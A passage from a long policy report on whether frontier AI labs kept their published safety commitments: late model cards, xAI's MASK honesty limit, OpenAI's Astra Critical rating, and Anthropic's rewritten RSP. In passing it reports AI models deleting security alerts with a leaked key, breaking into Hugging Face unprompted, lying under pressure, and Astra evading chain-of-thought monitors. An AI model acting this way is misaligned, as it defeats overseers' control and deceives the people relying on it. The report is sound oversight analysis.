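That card was more thorough than the one for Grok 4 in some ways. xAI had given outside evaluators an early version of the model, and it reported a new automated audit of how the model behaves under pressure. But two results were much worse than Grok 4's. On AgentHarm, which tests whether a model will carry out malicious tasks, the rate of harmful compliance rose from 14% to 30%. On AgentDojo, which tests whether attackers can hijack a model with hidden instructions, the rate of successful attacks rose from 2% to 33%. The test conditions may have differed, since xAI had measured Grok 4 with extra safety instructions. xAI printed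 Grok 4's scores beside the new ones in its table on honesty and flattery, where most results had improved, but not in the table with these two, so a reader would have to find the older card to notice the change.

Grok 4.5 came out on 8 July 2026, according to Constellation Research's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5* (2026). At launch, Handy AI's *Model Drop* warned businesses that need a model card for regulated work that Grok 4.5 didn't have one. SpaceXAI published the card six days later. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) gives its primary purpose as detailing what the model can do, and it covers coding, office work, research and search before the safety tests. The safety results are still substantial, covering cyberattacks, biology, attempts to get round the safeguards, and self-harm.

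Sources conflict on when xAI published the model card for Grok 4.6. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) is dated the day of the release, but a day later Forkast's *Grok 4.6 Matches GPT-5.6 Sol on Composite Intelligence* (2026) reported that the model had no card. Forkast may have missed it, or xAI may have posted it after the date on its cover. The card is the better evidence, though its date does not prove when the public could read it. Five days after that date, xAI corrected several results, including those on hacking, self-harm and honesty. It listed the corrections openly in a changelog, which counts in its favour.

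*SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* (Deutscher, 2026) describes new safeguards and reports the company's claim of record scores at blocking malicious requests in biology and hacking. It does not mention a model card, which is weak evidence that none existed, since a short product story could easily leave it out. xAI promises "detailed model cards for each of our frontier models" on its website, so a missing card would break that promise as well as an industry custom.

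Inexperience is a fair explanation for some of the delay in 2025, but it is less convincing for 2026, because xAI had by then published a card by release day three times. It also had the money to do so, having raised $20 billion in January, a month before SpaceX bought it. xAI has been late repeatedly over 17 months, with two kinds of document. But the delays are irregular, and the six-day delay for Grok 4.5 was much shorter than the earlier ones. The record fits a company that can publish on time but does not reliably delay a launch until the card is ready.

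### How much the law explains

The finished framework and the Grok 4 card came out before SB 53 became law on 29 September 2025, so that law did not require them. European duties may have contributed, since they had begun to apply 18 days before the documents came out, and xAI noted in the card that Grok 4 was available in the EU. But the Commission could not yet enforce those duties, and xAI was also being publicly criticized for releasing Grok 4 without a report. The timing alone is not enough to tell whether the duties or the criticism led xAI to publish.

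The law's influence on the later frameworks is much clearer. xAI took its new definition of a catastrophe from SB 53 and its four areas of risk from the European code. OpenAI's SB 53 framework of May 2026 uses the same four areas, which suggests the rules are making the labs' documents more alike.

The law has done less to get documents published on time. SB 53 requires a company to publish its report on a new frontier model before or at the same time as the release, as Mintz (2025) explained. xAI published three cards on time in the months before this requirement took effect, and at least two late after it did. xAI might argue that the Grok 4.20 beta did not count, because the law exempts access given mainly to develop or evaluate a model. That would be harder to argue for Grok 4.5, which xAI launched as a commercial product. The European code would not have prevented either delay, since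 it lets companies publish their model reports after release, as Transformer's *What the EU code of practice actually requires* noted.

SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million gives xAI little reason to delay a launch. The fine is 0.0004% of the $250 billion at which SpaceX valued xAI when it bought the company.

xAI has also resisted disclosure in court. It sued to block AB 2013, a separate California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, arguing that the law exposes trade secrets and compels speech, as Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, recounted. A judge refused in March 2026 to suspend the law while the case continued, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). xAI's appeal was still undecided in late November, Popular AI (2026), in *Can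 California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, reported.

Under a law it was fighting, xAI published a summary of its training data and attached it to its December framework. Much of the summary repeats the general description of the data in the Grok 4 card, but it also gives the dates on which each model began training. Those dates show how little xAI's first safety draft covered.

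## Obeying a published limit when a model reaches it

A limit in a safety framework puts little burden on a lab until one of its models reaches it. Then the lab must delay a product, pay for stronger safeguards or explain why the rule does not apply. Three of the five labs faced this choice, or critics said they did, in four cases between August 2025 and September 2026. xAI released a coding model that lied far more often than xAI's limit allowed. In February 2026 OpenAI and Google each released a stronger model and denied that their frameworks required them to do more. In August 2026 OpenAI slowed work on Astra, a model with exceptional hacking ability, and released it 27 days after first announcing the danger.

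### xAI and the MASK honesty limit

MASK measures whether a model lies under pressure. Testers ask a question neutrally to find out what the model believes, then ask it again in a situation that pushes the model to say something else. Giving the same wrong answer both times doesn't count as lying.

xAI's August 2025 framework made "a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK" a condition of release. Eight days later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model whose dishonesty rate on MASK was 71.9%.

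xAI's defence that the limit did not apply to a coding model has something to it, since a programmer who wants a bug fixed rarely pushes the model to lie. But a coding agent also reports on its own work, for example on whether the program passed its tests, and the user often relies on that report. Gallagher argues that the risk of losing control is, if anything, greater with models that act on their own.

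The framework's wording also gives xAI little support. The limit covers "system deployment" and has no exception for coding models. The closest thing is a passage that let xAI release a model despite a bad test result if the benefits outweighed the risks. To use that passage, xAI would have had to explain why this model's benefits outweighed its risks, but it argued instead that the limit did not apply.

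xAI's next reported result, for Grok 4.1 Thinking in November 2025, was 49%. Gallagher calls this an "honesty rate" and also says that it was "just below the threshold", but both descriptions cannot be right. xAI's limit applies to the share of lies, so a score of 49% is just below it only if the score counts lies. If the model had been honest 49% of the time, it could have lied as often as 51% of the time and failed. The 49% is therefore almost certainly a dishonesty rate, and Grok 4.1 Thinking passed by one percentage point.

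That pass is weak evidence that the limit restrained xAI. Lying under pressure almost half the time is still a poor result, and xAI might have released the same model if it had no limit. The coding model is more informative, because the limit would have required xAI to hold back a finished product.

### OpenAI and the missing safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI rated its new coding model High for cybersecurity in the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, published on 5 February 2026. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first OpenAI model to pass the company's thresholds on all three kinds of test it used: professional hacking puzzles, attacks on real flaws in web applications, and multi-step attacks on simulated networks. It succeeded in 12 of the 15 simulated network attacks, compared with 8 for its predecessor. OpenAI applied the High rating as a precaution because it could not rule out that the model had reached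 that level.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a High rating for cybersecurity requires, among other things, safeguards against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment". These should stop a model that works against its developers from doing damage while OpenAI's own staff use it. Nolan's *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (2026) reports that the Midas Project alleged OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards and had broken SB 53 by doing so.

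The dispute is about how to read two neighbouring columns in a table.

| Column | Entry for High cybersecurity |
|---|---|
| Risk | More and larger cyberattacks. "In conjunction with" long-range autonomy, a model could also get round OpenAI's own controls and hide other dangers |
| Safeguards | Tighter security; protection against misuse; protection against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment; help for cyberdefence |

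Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, without human direction.

OpenAI reads the two columns together, taking the safeguards as responses to the risks listed beside them. The only misalignment risk in the row arises when a model has both High hacking ability and long-range autonomy. OpenAI said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy, so the safeguards were not yet necessary. In the system card, it called its own wording "ambiguous" and promised to clarify it in future versions.

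The critics read the safeguards column literally. Its only condition is large-scale internal deployment, and it does not mention autonomy. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the text "doesn't look ambiguous to me". Gallagher reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz reached the same conclusion.

Another part of the framework supports the critics. A separate entry for long-range autonomy calls for a report on misalignment safeguards if a model with that capability is also rated High in any category. If OpenAI's reading were right, the cybersecurity rule would largely repeat that entry. OpenAI may well be describing what its staff meant to write, but the critics' reading fits the published words better.

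Even on OpenAI's reading, the company needed good grounds for saying that the model lacked long-range autonomy. It acknowledged in the card that it had no robust tests for this and relied on substitutes. Some of the card's other results point towards autonomy:

- OpenAI wrote that the simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy".
- Testers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model still making progress on difficult hacking tasks after tens of hours.
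- In one exercise the model found a key that OpenAI had left exposed by mistake, and used it to delete the security alerts that its attack had set off.

Other evidence favours OpenAI. Irregular, the outside testing company, gave the model a set of multi-stage attacks under realistic constraints, and the model solved none. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that the model was very capable of sabotage when told to attempt it but rarely acted deceptively. A spokesperson told Nolan that OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group had confirmed the judgement about autonomy.

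Still, OpenAI treated two similar uncertainties in opposite ways. It assumed that the model had High hacking ability because it could not rule this out, but assumed that the model lacked long-range autonomy even though it could not measure it well. Assuming High hacking ability called mainly for safeguards against misuse by customers, which OpenAI had spent months preparing. Assuming long-range autonomy would have required safeguards that OpenAI did not have. OpenAI wrote in the card that it monitored internal use only after the fact, and that this would not be "adequate for a Safeguards Report for internal deployment risks".

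The gap mattered within months, when models under test inside OpenAI broke into Hugging Face in July with no outside user directing them. These were different models, and the disputed safeguards might not have stopped them. But those safeguards were meant to reduce the risk of an internal model acting beyond its instructions.

In February the California attorney general's office declined to tell Nolan whether it was investigating the GPT-5.3-Codex release. It has since subpoenaed and sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) announced the subpoena in late September, and *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) announced the November lawsuit. The lawsuit's allegation of inadequate safeguards resembles the Midas Project's, but nothing in the announcements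 indicates that the state has taken up the complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex. The disputed clause therefore still has no official interpretation.

### Google and the upgraded Deep Think

Google's case is less clear than the other three because outsiders don't know which model it had released. Deep Think is a mode of Gemini that spends longer reasoning about hard problems. On 12 February 2026 Google released an upgraded version that scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. In its framework, as Gallagher quotes it, Google promises a new risk evaluation when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

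The Midas Project asked Google whether it had published new evaluations. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations still applied. When the group asked again, Google said that it had also run more safety evaluations and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch.

A week after the Deep Think release, Google launched Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. The Midas Project inferred that the upgraded Deep Think had already been running on this new model. If so, users had access to an unannounced frontier model for a week while Google referred people who asked to tests of the previous one. The inference is plausible, but it rests mainly on the timing and the size of the improvement.

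Google's rule depends on performance, not proven danger, and a rise from 31% to 85% on abstract puzzles is hard to call immaterial. The score does not show that Deep Think was dangerous, because solving such puzzles is very different from helping someone make a pathogen. A comparison with the previous version of Deep Think would also measure the upgrade more fairly, since Deep Think spends more computing on each question than standard Gemini 3 Pro does. But whether the improvement came from a new model or from longer reasoning matters little to the risk. If a model can plan an attack only when it has more time to think, the lab needs to test it with that extra time.

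Google's second answer is better than its first, because the rule as quoted commits Google to running an evaluation but not to publishing it. The additional tests may well have satisfied the rule. But Gallagher reports no results from those tests, and outsiders cannot tell what they covered. If Deep Think did run on a new frontier model, Google also had a legal problem, because SB 53 required it to publish a report by the day of release.

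The answer is also similar to Google's explanation in 2025 for the late Gemini 2.5 Pro card, which was that the model was experimental. Both explanations gave Google a reason not to publish new safety results at launch. This is some evidence of a habit, but it is weaker than the evidence against xAI, whose own test showed that its model had exceeded a numerical limit.

### OpenAI and the Critical rating for Astra

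Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can invent and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. OpenAI promised that if a model reached this level, the company would "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security standards to match.

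On 7 August 2026, in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company announced that it could not rule out this rating for Astra. The main events ran as follows:

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| After the Hugging Face breach in July | Paused some training of its latest models for two weeks |
| 7 August | Suspended work with Astra that did not yet meet new security controls |
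| 18 August | Kept its largest planned training run on hold and said it would revise its framework |
| 28 August | Restarted the large training run |
| 1 September | Confirmed the Critical rating and judged Astra's safeguards sufficient for release |
| 3 September | Released the model as GPT-6 Astra |

The two-week pause covered reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, on the latest models OpenAI intended to release. Other research and product work continued, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*. Forlini called the pause the first time OpenAI had paused any part of its AI development over safety.

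OpenAI says in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it paused the training after the Hugging Face breach so that it could secure its systems, and a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that "everything was paused after Hugging Face". The company discussed the pause and the Critical rating in the same announcement on 18 August, but the rating may not have prompted the pause. OpenAI's announcements don't give the dates of the two weeks, which may have begun before it had any reason to think that Astra was Critical. The suspension of some Astra work on 7 August and the extra monitoring of the work that continued are more clearly tied to the rating.

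#### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

OpenAI can reasonably argue that it obeyed its published limit. On 7 August it listed the controls it was introducing for Astra, including isolated test environments, encryption, restricted network access and monitoring of everything the model did as an agent. It suspended work that did not meet them. The framework requires a halt only until OpenAI has specified suitable standards, so work that met the new standards could continue.

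However, that reading makes the promise much weaker than it sounds. OpenAI sets the standards, so it can end a halt, or avoid one almost entirely, by writing them quickly. Some training and testing of Astra continued in August. Someone who read "halt further development" would probably have expected all of it to stop, at least briefly.

OpenAI also released Astra, its first Critical model, before updating its framework. The April 2025 version had left the Critical standard for later, and OpenAI wrote in it that it expected to update the document before any of its models reached Critical. It was still rewriting the framework on 18 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), and it linked to the April 2025 version when it confirmed Astra's rating on 1 September. This was not a clear breach, because OpenAI had stated an expectation, not made a promise.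 But outsiders had no standard, fixed in advance, against which to check OpenAI's judgement that the safeguards were sufficient.

OpenAI partly kept the promise. It restricted Astra's development, strengthened its safeguards and delayed the release, but it did not stop all development or finish the new rules first.

The duty to halt may have begun earlier, if experts were right to tell Nolan in July that the models in the Hugging Face breach had reached Critical. On 7 August OpenAI said it had rated one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, only High, but did not mention the other, a more capable unreleased model. If that model was Critical, the two-week pause met part of the framework's requirements, although OpenAI gave a different reason for it.

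#### How strong the safeguards were at release

OpenAI published considerable evidence that Astra was safer than GPT-5.6 Sol. When testers used tricks to get forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. OpenAI also built a test based on the Hugging Face breach. The test gave a model a very hard task and the chance to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving it. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them in 56% of runs without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. At first, OpenAI gave only a small group of testers access to Astra for advanced cybersecurity work.

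These results are encouraging, but a refusal rate of 91.5% means that the model did not refuse about one such request in twelve. OpenAI relies on further filters and monitors to catch those. Some of the monitors read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting, and this monitoring works less well on Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra can control its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. Astra sometimes evaded the internal monitors during sabotage tasks when OpenAI told it to try.

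OpenAI disclosed this weakness on the day of release. Six days later it added a warning to the card that an absence of observed failures does not prove the model is reliable in other settings. This openness counts in OpenAI's favour, but the company released a Critical model while still investigating a weakness in one of its main protections.

#### Whether OpenAI gives way under pressure

Before August, OpenAI's record suggested that its rules loosened when they became inconvenient. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had once said it would not release a model above "medium" risk. The April 2025 framework dropped that ceiling and allowed OpenAI to release a more dangerous model if it judged the safeguards sufficient. It also allowed OpenAI to reduce its safeguards if a rival released a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards, provided, among other conditions, that OpenAI said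 so publicly and remained more protective than the rival. The narrow reading of the GPT-5.3-Codex rule in February 2026 fit the same pattern.

The Astra case is evidence against that view. OpenAI could probably have argued that Astra fell short of Critical, since the phrase "of all severity levels" leaves much room for dispute. Instead, it acted before it was certain of the rating, then confirmed the rating itself. It also did not invoke the exception for a rival's release when it announced Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no frontier lab had previously committed to slowing one of its own models because of cyber risks. OpenAI did so six months after Anthropic dropped its central pause commitment.

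OpenAI did more than a lab that always put speed first would have done. It delayed the release by some weeks and postponed its largest training run. It also introduced new monitoring, which it estimated in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) added about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered.

But in August much of the outside pressure pushed OpenAI towards caution. Its models had just attacked another company, California had opened an investigation, and a second breach would have been far more damaging than a few weeks' delay. According to Forlini, OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face breach. That may be true of the later measures, but by OpenAI's own account the breach led to the two-week pause.

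OpenAI's strong position may also have made the delay easier to bear. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* relayed the argument that only the leaders are in a position to ease off. The Astra case shows that OpenAI will slow down after a public accident when the setback is moderate. It would be a harder test if another of its models reached Critical when there had been no recent accident and a rival was about to release a better one.

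## Changing the promise: Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

When OpenAI's Astra reached the Critical level in August 2026, OpenAI's framework still contained a promise to halt development. Anthropic had given up a similar promise six months earlier. Since 2023 it had said it would not train or release a model capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptably low. Version 3.0 of its RSP, which took effect on 24 February 2026, commits Anthropic to a delay in only two situations, both of which depend on what its competitors are doing. Anthropic has still held back or delayed models several times since then, although the RSP did not require it to.

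### How the 2023 policy worked

The first RSP sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which Anthropic modelled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs.

| Level | Kind of model | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | No meaningful catastrophic risk, such as a chess program | None needed |
| ASL-2 | Early signs of dangerous abilities, but little practical help beyond a search engine (Anthropic's models in 2023) | Basic security, training to refuse harmful requests |
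| ASL-3 | Substantially more risk of catastrophic misuse, or some ability to act alone | Security against criminals and other non-state thieves, strong barriers to misuse |
| ASL-4 and above | Left for later | Left for later |

Anthropic would pause if a model was about to reach a level whose safeguards were not ready. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, describes this as a commitment to pause both development and release.

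For the pause to work, Anthropic had to notice that a model was nearing the danger threshold before it crossed it. It therefore tested models each time their "effective compute" grew fourfold. This measure combines the computing power used in training with improvements in training efficiency. Anthropic also aimed to set a warning level that models would reach while still a sixfold increase in effective compute away from the threshold. A model just below the warning level at one test could have at most four times as much effective compute by the next, so it would still be below the threshold.

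Anthropic did not fully keep to this scheme. In October 2024 it disclosed that its latest tests had been three days late, that some had omitted standard techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and that the tests in one area had not been designed around the sixfold margin. It judged that none of this had made its models meaningfully less safe. In version 2.0, published the same day, it doubled the interval between tests from three months to six and replaced the numerical margin with informal estimates. Both changes had a reasonable technical defence, since rushed tests can miss things and nobody could measure the margin well, but they also loosened rules that Anthropic had found hard to meet.

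### ASL-3 and the edits made just before it

Anthropic first activated ASL-3 on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It could no longer rule out that the model could help a novice make a biological or chemical weapon, though it had not established that the model could do so. The most visible new safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate AI models that check what users ask and what Claude writes, and block dangerous material.

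Anthropic (2026) says it developed these classifiers because it needed them to comply with the RSP. This is the company's own account, but the sequence supports it, because Anthropic wrote the requirement first and had the safeguard in place when a model needed it.

Anthropic also changed the requirements twice in the eight weeks before the launch. In version 2.1, dated 31 March 2025, it dropped a promise to define each level's tests by the time it had a model at the level below. This allowed it to release an ASL-3 model without having decided what would trigger ASL-4. Anthropic explained that dangerous abilities do not appear in neat groups, and promised instead to review all its thresholds whenever it moved to stronger safeguards.

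Version 2.2 followed on 14 May, eight days before the launch. Until then the ASL-3 security standard had covered all insiders except highly sophisticated employees working for a foreign state. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for states. Anthropic reasoned that the main biological danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to result from a trick that defeats the safeguards for everyone than from theft. It also argued that few employees were capable of stealing the model.

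One weakness in this reasoning is that someone who steals a model's weights can publish them, after which anyone can run the model without classifiers. Anthropic could also have made the argument at any time after it rewrote the standard in October 2024. It did so a week before the standard first applied, which suggests that it fitted the rule to the security it had ready. In its favour, Anthropic recorded the change and its reasons in a public changelog.

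### Version 3.0 against the old text

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a complete rewrite. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic moved several of its old commitments from the first category to the second.

| Subject | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
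| General promise | No training or release of models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards keep the risk acceptable | Removed |
| Less careful competitors | Anthropic starts from strong safeguards and may lower them | Anthropic starts from weaker safeguards and adds stronger ones if rivals do, or if it has a clear lead |
| Security that can stop a state from stealing the weights | Required at higher thresholds | Recommended for the industry |
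| AI that automates AI research | Two thresholds; at the lower one Anthropic must make a written case that it has reduced the risks to an acceptable level | One threshold, equivalent to the old upper one; no duty to make that case |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Covered | Not covered |
| Sabotage by an AI system | No separate category | Separate category |
| ASL-3 safeguards | Required | Still required |

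So Anthropic did not lower any safeguard it already had. It gave up promises about stronger ones that it would need later.

#### When Anthropic must now delay

Version 3.0 requires a delay in two situations:

- Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It must then hold back until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk. The duty ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
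- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, has contained the risk. It must then hold back until its own precautions are at least as good.

These clauses leave out two important cases. "Highly capable" refers to a model's power to speed up AI research, so a model that could help experts design a new pathogen would not trigger either clause unless it could also transform AI research. The clauses also do not apply in a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Anthropic argues that stopping alone would achieve least in such a race, because the careless company would carry on, but the danger is also likely to be greatest then. Anthropic wrote in February that this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

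Williams and Freund also point out that, with the general promise gone, it is unclear whether Anthropic would pause even if it failed to keep the ASL-3 safeguards it still promises unconditionally.

### What Anthropic added in return

Version 3.0 created two kinds of public document. In a Risk Report, due every three to six months, Anthropic must estimate the overall danger from its models and explain why it thinks the benefits justify that danger. The reports also cover models used only inside the company if they pose significantly more risk than the public ones. If Anthropic defends a decision largely by arguing that rival models are just as dangerous, both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. The other document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, lists safety goals with target dates. Anthropic says these goals are not binding, and it grades its own progress.

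Anthropic must get an independent review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that an outside researcher could not judge the conclusion.

#### The reports in practice

The 186-page August 2026 report included several disclosures that a company concerned only with its image would have left out. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) says that Anthropic raised one risk rating from "very low" to "low" because of its models' recent hacking incidents. The report also revealed two unreleased models more capable than Claude Mythos 5, one of which Anthropic's staff were using heavily. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its argument about misaligned models on eight numbered claims, then lists ways they could be wrong, including that models may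 recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

The most damaging disclosure concerned ASL-3 itself. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) recounts that Anthropic had run 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months with its bioweapon classifiers switched off. Outsiders know about this because Anthropic reported it. Anthropic also downgraded a verdict it had given in February. Switching off the classifiers may not have broken the letter of the policy, because since 2024 the ASL-3 standard has allowed access controls and monitoring to replace some safeguards for sufficiently trusted users. Even so, an 11-month gap in a safeguard that Anthropic had promised to maintain matters more than a weaker clause about future models.

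METR reviewed two parts of the report, but with less independence than Anthropic promises for compulsory reviews. Anthropic could veto publication of the October review, which covered the section on misaligned models, or remove any passage from it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic removed nothing and that their conclusions did not change. They worked only from the internal version of the report.

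For its November review, METR had far more access, including to private data, and it disagreed with Anthropic on an important point. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The disagreement appears in the review's first lines, even though Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from this review too.

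Anthropic has completed some of the work in its Roadmap. In April it reported that it had launched its planned research projects on unusually strong security. In October it finished an automated system for finding ways past its biological classifiers, almost three months early, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. The goal was for the system to match or beat everything that outside participants in Anthropic's reward programme had found. That goal is demanding and fairly measurable, although Anthropic both set it and judged the result.

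### The revisions up to version 3.4

Anthropic revised the policy four more times in 2026:

- Version 3.1 (2 April) stated that Anthropic remains free to pause in situations that the policy does not cover.
- Version 3.2 (29 April) let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request an outside review and required its approval of the reviewers.
- Version 3.3 (26 May) redefined the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. A model now reaches it by doing work for which a well-funded team would otherwise need one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. Previously it was enough to give such a team significant help.
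- Version 3.4 (8 July) changed the threshold for automated AI research. It also guaranteed the fully unredacted Risk Reports to at least 200 employees, where earlier versions had promised them to all staff with regular clearance.

Version 3.2 improved oversight, since the trustees have no financial stake in the company. Anthropic said version 3.4 reduced the internal readership because the company had grown and some material was sensitive. But fewer employees can now check whether the version shared with staff and the public leaves out something important.

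The research threshold matters most because it also defines a highly capable model, and so determines when the delay clauses can apply. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the threshold is met if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly in large part because of automation.

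Doubling the speed means fitting two years' progress into one. Suppose in a normal year computing power triples and training methods become three times as efficient, so effective compute grows ninefold. At double speed, it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year. Doubling the speed is much harder than doubling what each researcher produces, because research also depends on chips, data and time.

The July revision clarified that a large contribution from AI does not meet the threshold if the overall pace of progress stays the same. If AI tools doubled the pace of research while a shortage of chips halved it, Anthropic would not count the threshold as met. Anthropic says the threshold should capture the start of runaway improvement, which a constant pace does not show, but the definition also makes the threshold harder to reach.

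Anthropic still listed version 3.4 as the current policy on 2 December 2026.

### The separate document for California

Under SB 53, California enforces Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, not the RSP. Anthropic published the framework in December 2025, shortly before the law took effect. Version 3.0 of the RSP describes the policy as voluntary and leaves legal duties to separate compliance frameworks. If Anthropic published no Risk Report for a year, it would break the RSP, but it would break SB 53 only if the compliance framework contained the same promise.

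Critics object that the binding document contains less than the voluntary policy. Only the voluntary policy includes the Roadmap, the Risk Reports, the Trust's part in choosing reviewers and the two delay clauses. Anthropic could therefore rewrite its best-known promise in February without changing the document the attorney general can enforce.

Although the compliance framework is thinner than the RSP in some ways, it covers cyberattacks and nuclear and radiological weapons, for which the RSP has no thresholds. OpenAI also keeps two documents. The law forbids materially misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, so Anthropic would run a legal risk if it claimed to follow the RSP while ignoring it. But the law does not require Anthropic to follow the RSP.

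### The case for dropping the promise

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine in February 2026 that it would not have helped anyone for Anthropic to stop training models while its competitors continued. This is a collective action problem. If the most careful company stops, the others set the pace, and it loses its influence and the advanced models it needs for safety research.

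Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, also argued that it would let staff report dangers more candidly. Under the old policy, he said, staff were under pressure to find that a model had not crossed a threshold, because finding that it had could bring enormous costs or a complete stop. He also argued that the strictest security standard, meant to stop the most capable states, was not currently achievable, and that adequate regulation looked unlikely.

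In its announcement, Anthropic also attributed the change to ambiguous test results. It had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but the results were too unclear for that. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but those tests did not show that the risk was high either. Laboratory trials took so long that newer models were out before the results came in.

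Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably. They thought Anthropic could keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and use an exception, or drop it openly, and they preferred the last option. They also note that the promise had never been absolute. The 2023 text allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024 Anthropic widened this exception to cover any competitor about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

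### The case against

The critics' main argument is that a promise to make sacrifices means nothing if the company withdraws it when it has to make them. Competition was no surprise in February 2026, since OpenAI and Google were already racing when Anthropic wrote the first RSP. The policy was meant to show that a company could restrain itself despite that race.

The timing supports the critics. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower of its two thresholds for automated research, but that a crossing was getting harder to rule out with confidence. Crossing it would have obliged Anthropic to make a written case that it had reduced the dangers of misalignment to an acceptable level. Two weeks later version 3.0 removed that threshold. Anthropic does not seem to have been avoiding the work, because it published a report on the sabotage risk from Opus 4.6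 on 10 February. But after the change it was free to decide whether to make such a case again.

The exception for competitors doesn't fully answer the criticism. Williams and Freund write that many people took the pause promise to be binding and that Anthropic did not correct them. The company benefited from that impression when it recruited staff and dealt with governments. Karnofsky himself acknowledges that the old policy implied commitments to pause, and he calls the move away from them the biggest change in version 3.0.

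Later evidence gives some support to Karnofsky's argument about honesty. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told investors in a prospectus that it had met the threshold for automated research, based on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, puts that model below the threshold, though with some uncertainty. Because a false statement in a prospectus can lead to lawsuits, Anthropic's admission to investors is strong evidence that it was not using its narrower definition to avoid ever reaching the threshold.

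The same admission shows how the February rewrite benefited Anthropic. Under version 2.2, a model at the equivalent threshold would have required security capable of stopping state attackers. Anthropic withdrew that promise less than nine months before announcing that it expected to build such a model. The rule applied to actual models, so it might not yet have bound Anthropic in November, but it soon would have if the company's forecast is right.

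### What Anthropic did without the promise

#### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, six weeks after version 3.0, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but declined to release it generally. The model could find and exploit serious flaws in widely used software with little human help. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave access to a limited group of organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had similar tools.

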